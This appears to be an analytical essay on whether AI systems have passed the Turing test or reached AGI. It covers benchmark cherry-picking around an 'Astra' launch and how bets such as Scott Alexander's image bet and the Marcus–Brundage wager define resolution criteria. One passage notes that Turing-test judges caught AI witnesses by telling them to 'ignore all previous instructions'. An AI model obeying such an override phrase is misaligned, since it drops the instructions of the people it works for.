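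All the language models got a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human and some background, such as recent news. Jones and Bergen also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with a *persona* added to the prompt. In the Prolific games, the persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, and never ends a sentence with a full stop. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot an obvious machine.

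The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human. A judge who guessed at random would do so half the time.

| System | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

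Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%. This is easier with fewer games, because a small sample makes it harder to show that a system is worse than chance. Llama's 45% with the students comes from 108 games, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

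The persona doubled how often GPT-4.5 passed as human, without any change to the model's weights. Jones and Bergen ask whether the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference" because a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That is a fair point about what GPT-4.5 can do, but anyone who reports that "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" should mention the persona, because without it students usually spotted the model.

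The judges' questions also affect what the result means. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Not knowing something was a good sign that a witness was human. Some judges decided ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

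Gonçalves gives the result more weight. He accepts that language models now pass Turing's test, and thinks this taught us that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who, before this happened, would have said that learning a language takes no intelligence. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, replies, in effect, that Turing never said his test measured thinking. Turing found the question of whether machines can think too vague and replaced it with one that people could settle, and a pass answers only that second question.

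Gonçalves also argues that Turing meant to exclude machines engineered specifically to pass his test. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be a gross form of cheating. Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5's persona prompt because it had worked best of five in an earlier trial. Gonçalves doesn't discuss this prompt, but choosing it that way looks a lot like coaching. However, a few lines of prompt could not have taught GPT-4.5 English, which it learned in ordinary training.

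Most objections to the Turing test result are old. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that judges are easy to fool back to 1964, and ELIZA soon gave people good reason to believe it. By the early 1980s, philosophers were arguing that good conversation would not prove intelligence. People who repeat these points today are not changing their standard in response to the result. Someone who called the Turing test decisive in 2024 and now wants a two-hour version with expert judges should explain the change, although the small talk in these games would be a good reason for it.

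When people played against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they convinced the judge in only 27% of games. A rule that an intelligent being must win this game would exclude most of the humans who played it. The students didn't become less intelligent by losing, so a loss is weak evidence about a machine's intelligence too.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Astra's launch in September 2026 set off the same argument on a larger scale. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, but definitions vary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also said people may look back in a few years and decide that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally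 claim this in its launch materials.

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No single person meets that standard, but OpenAI published it years before anyone could claim to have met it, so it isn't a case of moving the goalposts.

Showing that Astra meets it would require results on most kinds of paid work. The launch materials include a few tests of that sort. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which Business Standard describes as realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, another test of workplace tasks. None of these figures comes with a human score for comparison, so they can't settle the question. But a near-perfect score on puzzle games provides very little evidence about performance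 on paid work.

Brockman later loosened the claim further. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that we are moving into the AGI era whether you count from this model, the last one or the next one. No single model's result could disprove this. Promoters can make the standard for AGI easier to meet, just as critics can make it harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle-game benchmark, was more careful, calling Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation but saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

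ARC Prize also admitted it was wrong to expect that a model might solve the games but would need far more actions than people do. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported this as a milestone. The result bears directly on its definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

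ARC Prize is still responsible for some of the confusion. It put "AGI" in the benchmark's name and says the series aims to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. A reader who then hears that a model scored 99.9% could understandably think the gap has closed.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called Astra impressive and, going by several reports, a genuine advance. He denied that it was AGI and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were. He expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and pointed to ten tasks he had named in a bet at the end of 2024. He chose those tasks long before Astra existed, so he can't have invented them to avoid giving it credit.

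Marcus also read the result as support for his view, which he has argued for nearly a decade, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize had described Astra's shorthand notes in roughly those terms. But Astra may have learned to write such notes through ordinary training. If so, people who argued that training would be enough could also cite the result as support. Marcus himself says we don't know much about how the system works.

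Part of the disagreement comes from the word AGI itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns that talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people seem to share a goal but mean different things by it. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had given no definition. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met one or two of the points. The two men could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

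### One launch page with two stories

The comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% began on OpenAI's own launch page, in a table row that also listed 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI noted only in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. Business Standard wrote that the 99.9% needs a caveat every time someone quotes it, and Live Science also reported the 62.7%.

Fortune reported that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. Both numbers are among ARC Prize's own results, for different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI's page says that it reports the best score at any effort, so the simplest explanation is that somebody swapped one official result for another. Live Science also repeated the suspicion of two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, that shifting figures like this come from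 "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Choosing the higher result is still picking the best of several runs, but it added only 1.3 points to Astra's score.

Readers of the same launch page could conclude that Astra was a large improvement on Sol or almost none, depending on which benchmark they looked at. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, Astra got 61.2 and Sol got 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.7. Live Science presented the flat score as independent evidence against OpenAI's results, but OpenAI had published it too. On other tests in the tables, Astra beat Sol by less than half a point on a biology benchmark called LifeSciBench, but by 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science.

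### Which benchmarks builders choose to show

By the time a company releases a model, it usually has far more benchmark scores than it publishes. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model because they are a fairly cheap way to check its progress. The company then chooses which scores to put in the announcement.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied those choices in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 builders, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, appeared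 in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Someone comparing two models by their announcements would often have found few tests in common.

Builders also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers say it measures coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek and Mistral listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence".

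Builders seemed willing to keep using benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report. Builders had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks they tested their own models on.

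Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" that help them tell a story of progress. The findings about labels are the best evidence for this, since LiveCodeBench's label changed between announcements even though it was still a coding test.

The figures on benchmarks that appear only once are harder to interpret. Some of those benchmarks came out late in the year and had little time to appear again. The study also covers models that make images, audio and video, which need their own tests. The data cover only one year, so they can't show how often a company drops a benchmark from one year to the next. Within 2025, mathematics and coding tests became less common in announcements, and agent tests became more common.

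Baack and colleagues could see only the scores that companies published, and showing that companies hide bad results would require the unpublished scores too. But selective publication can mislead readers even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 benchmarks, and each measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. By luck alone, the largest measured gain will average between 5 and 6 points. A company that publishes only its best few results could announce steady progress when there was none.

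### When a harder test is fair

Critics and builders both have a good reason to change tests, because old ones saturate. The move from mathematics and coding tests to tests of agents may be partly marketing, but we would also expect it from honest researchers whose old tests had become too easy.

An early example is GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks released in 2018. Notes from the Circus describes how GLUE's creators reported a little over a year later that models had passed the level of non-expert humans, and then released a harder set called SuperGLUE. For the new set, they left out tasks that were too hard for people without much training and tasks that were too easy for the machines of the time. The essay objects that they chose tasks this way only because they needed scores that spread out, not because of any theory of language understanding.

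That seems too harsh, because a test can't measure anything if all the models get similar scores. SuperGLUE also kept to tasks that ordinary people could do, so its standard doesn't exclude people. But leaving out the tasks that machines already do well leaves those on which they do worst compared with people, so the new test makes the gap look wider than it is across language tasks in general. People can use such a test to compare models, but should be wary of headlines about how far machines still lag behind humans.

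*Summits and Goalposts* uses the ARC benchmarks as its example of fair replacement. The essay was written before Astra, when the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. It argues that a fourth version would not be a moved goalpost, because each version has come with an explanation of what it tests and a new way for machines to fail or succeed. François Chollet, who designed the benchmarks, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and has kept building tests around that definition.

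The next version may be harder to defend on these grounds. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the systems that produce AI. Ordinary people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but most have never invented anything important, and very few could improve an AI system. If the new test has no human baseline, a model could fail it and still match most people, so critics would be wrong to treat that failure as proof that machines lack human intelligence.

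Companies should also keep reporting results on old tests when they adopt new ones. OpenAI's launch table for Astra still lists the first two ARC benchmarks, where Astra beat Sol by 1.0 and 2.5 points. These rows are useless for advertising, but they let readers see that models have little room left to improve on the older tests. When a company drops a test on which its models could still improve a lot, readers have more reason to ask what the missing score was.

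## Do bets and criteria written in advance settle the argument?

Someone accused of moving the goalposts has a good defence if they wrote down their standard before the result came in. A bet makes both sides do this by agreeing on *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that determine who wins a bet or how a forecasting question is settled. Good criteria fix the task, the grader, the help a model may have, the number of attempts and the date before anyone knows the outcome. This stops sceptics from adding a requirement after a model passes and enthusiasts from looking for a more lenient grader after it fails.

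### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022 OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a description but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability *compositionality*. The blogger Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix the problem within months. One of his commenters, Vitor, thought an image generator would need an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

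Alexander gave his reasons in *My Bet*. Gary Marcus had published lists of things that language models got wrong, and Alexander had watched the next model get many of them right. When he reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, a later version of GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded.

Alexander and Vitor agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on 1 June 2025, with Alexander choosing the model. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern Branwen would judge if they disagreed.

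Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed to have won using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. He graded the pictures himself and accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer.

His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and judge models, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because the bell was arguably on its rump rather than its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

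Surge tried again in January 2024 with newer models, and the best of them passed two prompts. Users of one prediction market had put the chance of a win at 62%, and the 85 forecasters who answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) on the forecasting website Metaculus had put it at 90%. Both groups had to predict how strict the grader would be as well as how much the models would improve.

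On the final date, ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander announced the result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

| Scene | Imagen, 2022, graded by Alexander | Same pictures, graded by Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024, graded by Surge | Imagen 3, December 2024, graded by Alexander | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
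|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
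| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best-of-ten rule made the bet easier to win than it sounds. If a model gets each picture right only 10% of the time, and the pictures are independent, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one right in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. With one picture per prompt, that second chance would be below 1%. GPT-4o did not need the extra attempts, but a model that got most pictures wrong could have won Alexander the bet.

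### What the loser and the critics said

Vitor conceded. He said that he had been slightly too pessimistic and that the prompts had been a bit too easy. He also pointed out that he would have won a two-year bet. He still thought that compositionality was one of the main weaknesses of current models.

He also complained that Alexander had swapped in the robots, announced a win, withdrawn it and announced another, all without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised. Writing the terms down didn't prevent Alexander from changing them, but it made the change visible to everyone.

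In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and that success on a few prompts doesn't show a general ability. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

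Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. This is a good answer to the memorisation objection, but it doesn't show that the model can handle harder scenes. Alexander had already reported that GPT-4o didn't get it quite right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key.

So the two men agreed that GPT-4o could draw short scenes and made mistakes with long ones. Marcus took the mistakes as a sign that the model lacked a general ability. Alexander compared them to the mistakes a person makes when trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and thought that people and machines differ only in the depth of the patterns they can match. The terms of the bet gave no way to choose between these explanations. Alexander had allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote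 that a developer could fix a stupid chatbot's known mistakes without giving it anything like human intelligence.

Image models have improved since then. In April 2026, Willison posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car behind them. But one picture that somebody chose to share is weak evidence of reliability. Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy", but he had found half a dozen in under an hour in 2025, and repeating that search with the same time limit would be a fair test.

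### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they chose. A panel of judges will decide whether AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

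| Task, in shortened form | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | People who have seen the film must judge |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives | Fairly easy, once somebody writes good questions |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Facts are easy to check; "engaging" is a matter of taste |
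| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Easy for one game; "almost any" needs a sample of games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | The cases are easy to check; persuasiveness needs lawyers |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from talks with a non-expert | Hard, because tests can find bugs but can't prove there are none |
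| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Very hard |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Very hard |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Very hard, and real prizes often come decades later |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can verify | Mostly easy, though somebody must check that the theorem is still the same one |

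If AI does everything on the list except the book, the screenplay and the discovery, it scores seven, which is below the threshold. Brundage therefore can't win unless AI does at least one of these three tasks, which are the hardest. One reader of the announcement noted that very few people can do any of them, and thought they went well beyond human-level AI. The software task may also be above the human standard, since professional programmers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

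Someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to accept Brundage's odds. But in a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance. On related questions, they gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs. People could therefore expect rapid progress and still expect Marcus to win.

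According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in the first year, by the end of 2025.

The bet is still open in October 2026, with almost 15 months to run. GPT-6 Astra's results on the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task. But the judges would have to decide how far those results count towards "almost any new video game", and whether the bet allows the memory software that raised Astra's score.

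### An old game and a contest that no longer runs

Forecasting websites use resolution criteria too, and theirs sometimes have to last for many years. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
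- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item says that a cup wouldn't fit in a drawer because it was too tall, and asks what was too tall.
- It does as well as the top quarter of students on the full maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
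- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game, so four specialised programs under one name don't qualify. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

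These conditions are more precise than "Pulitzer-calibre", but precise conditions can go out of date. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so no organisers remain to award the prize. GPT-4.5 with a persona convinced most of the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment that it was human, but the conversations lasted five minutes at most, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that test was "of the type" required.

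The SAT condition may be harder for newer models to meet, even though they are better at maths. A company that trains on much of the web has probably collected more than ten SAT exams, so its model could get every question right and still break the limit on exams in the training data. Outsiders couldn't check this without seeing that data.

*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their models on it. A hundred hours of play at 60 frames a second is 21.6 million frames, so running a large model on even a small share of them could be expensive. Guides to the game are online, so a tester would have to decide whether a model that has read them still counts as learning the game.

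The single-system rule raises a problem that barely existed in 2020. Astra wrote its own programs for some ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness allowed it. If a language model writes a program that explores the 24 rooms, some people would say that one system used a tool, and others would say that a separate program played the game.

As a result, the forecasts depend partly on whether anyone runs the tests. If different systems met all four conditions between them, but no single system met them all, the question would stay open. A single company could probably help settle it sooner by testing one model on all four and publishing the results.

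The community's median date has moved in both directions.

| Date of the copy | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

The community's median forecast could have moved from April 2027 to August 2028 without any loss of confidence in AI progress, because time had passed without the question resolving. In August 2025, the forecast gave a 25% chance of resolution by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027, and 75% by June 2030. By late July 2026, roughly a third of that probability belonged to dates that had already passed. Removing those dates and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged moves the median to late 2028 or 2029, at least as late as the community's new median.

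Their stated reasons don't help much. In the copy from October 2025, the "key factor" with the most votes (27) was a Chinese war against Taiwan. A joke about an AI studying art in Vienna had 22. A serious suggestion about agents that can reliably complete more than 50 steps had one vote, and another about limits on electricity and chips had none.

### Comparing the three

| | Image bet | Marcus and Brundage | Metaculus question |
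|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Whether an orange ball is red; where a llama's tail begins | "Reliably", "engaging", "Oscar-calibre" | "Of the type that would win"; "unified" |
| Judge | A named person, if the two sides disagree | A panel | The author and two experts he picks, if people disagree |
| Permitted help | Fixed prompts; one side picks the model | Little or no human help for three tasks; the other tasks set few limits | One system, working from images in the exam and the game |
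| Attempts | The best of ten pictures counts | The tasks set no number | A limit on hours of play, but none on reruns |

The image bet had the clearest rules and the least ambitious task, which is probably why its result was easy to accept in the end. Even so, ten raters split evenly on an image of a llama. The other two cover much more of what people mean by intelligence, and their judges will have to interpret the terms as well as apply them.

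A named judge helps only if they will be available. Metaculus has scheduled its question to close in 2200, so the author who is supposed to rule on disputes could die before then.

Both of the broader sets of criteria use the word "reliably" without giving a success rate, so a company can truthfully publish its best run while a critic truthfully publishes the worst.

### Rewriting one of the tasks

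The novel-reading task is worth making more precise, because it tests something ordinary people can do and new novels come out every month. As it stands, the judges would have to decide which novels to use, which questions to ask, and how many mistakes "reliably" allows. Two people who wanted a clear answer could agree on these terms in advance.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI system available by 31 December 2027 can answer questions about a new novel about as well as ordinary readers can |
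| Model access | The side that expects a pass names one dated version of one system, which any paying customer could use by that date; the same version reads every novel |
| Settings | Any reasoning effort, up to $50 per novel |
| Prompt and harness | The same side may develop them on three older novels, then must publish and freeze them before the test |
| Tools | The system may take notes, search the novel's text and run code; it has no internet access |
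| Items | 20 novels first published in January 2028, drawn at random from the lists of five large publishers; ten questions on each, half of them about things the book implies but never states |
| Attempts | One answer per question, of at most 60 words; testers repeat a run only if the software crashes before giving an answer |
| Human comparison | Three ordinary readers per novel answer the same questions with the book in front of them |
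| Grader | Three other people who have read the novel mark each answer right or wrong against a key written beforehand, without knowing who or what gave it; the majority decides, and an invented event makes an answer wrong |
| Pass rate | 180 of the 200 answers, or the human readers' average if that is lower |
| Disputes | Either side may challenge up to ten grades within two weeks; a person both sides named before the test checks each against the book, again without knowing its source, and that ruling is final |
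| If the test fails to happen | The bet is void if there is no result by 30 June 2028 |

With 200 questions, luck would rarely decide the result. If the pass mark is 180 and the answers are independent, a system that is right 85% of the time would pass only about 3% of tests, while one that is right 95% of the time would almost always pass. Questions about the same book are not fully independent, so the real margin of error would be somewhat larger.

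The last row prevents the Loebner problem, in which the institution that was supposed to check a condition closes while the condition is still open. Freezing the prompt and harness stops the tester from trying different versions until one passes.

But these terms are expensive. Each novel needs one question-writer, three readers and three graders, so people must read 140 books. At eight hours a book and $20 an hour, that costs $22,400, which is more than Brundage stands to lose on all ten tasks. People often write vague criteria because precise ones cost too much to apply.

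### What a settled bet leaves open

Criteria written in advance can establish whether a particular event happened, as they did in the image bet. In 2022 Alexander, who eventually won the bet, believed that Imagen had passed. Because the terms were public, strangers could compare his pictures with them and show that he had been too generous. Three years later, the same terms kept Vitor and Marcus from denying that GPT-4o had succeeded.

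The argument against relying on such bets is that people have to choose something a judge can decide, and then tend to treat the result as an answer to the question they cared about. Vitor and Alexander disagreed about whether image models need a model of the world. They bet on pictures of foxes and basketballs because nobody knew how to grade an internal model of the world. Vitor said in 2022 that the bet couldn't settle the matter scientifically, but was a way to make people's intuitions precise enough to be wrong.

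That objection is convincing about what a result means, but it doesn't justify vague criteria. If people can't agree on whether a model drew the scene, they won't agree on what the drawing shows about the model's understanding.

Bettors can narrow the remaining gap by writing down what they will conclude from each outcome, as well as who will pay. In a discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a reader asked the bettor, Kelvin, how his views would change if AI didn't come close to gold at the mathematics olympiad. He said he would conclude that search methods that work in games such as Go are much harder to extend to mathematics, and that superintelligence is further away than he had thought. Marcus and Brundage could still do the same by each saying now what he would believe about AI if the final count were seven, with only the book, the screenplay and the discovery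 missing.
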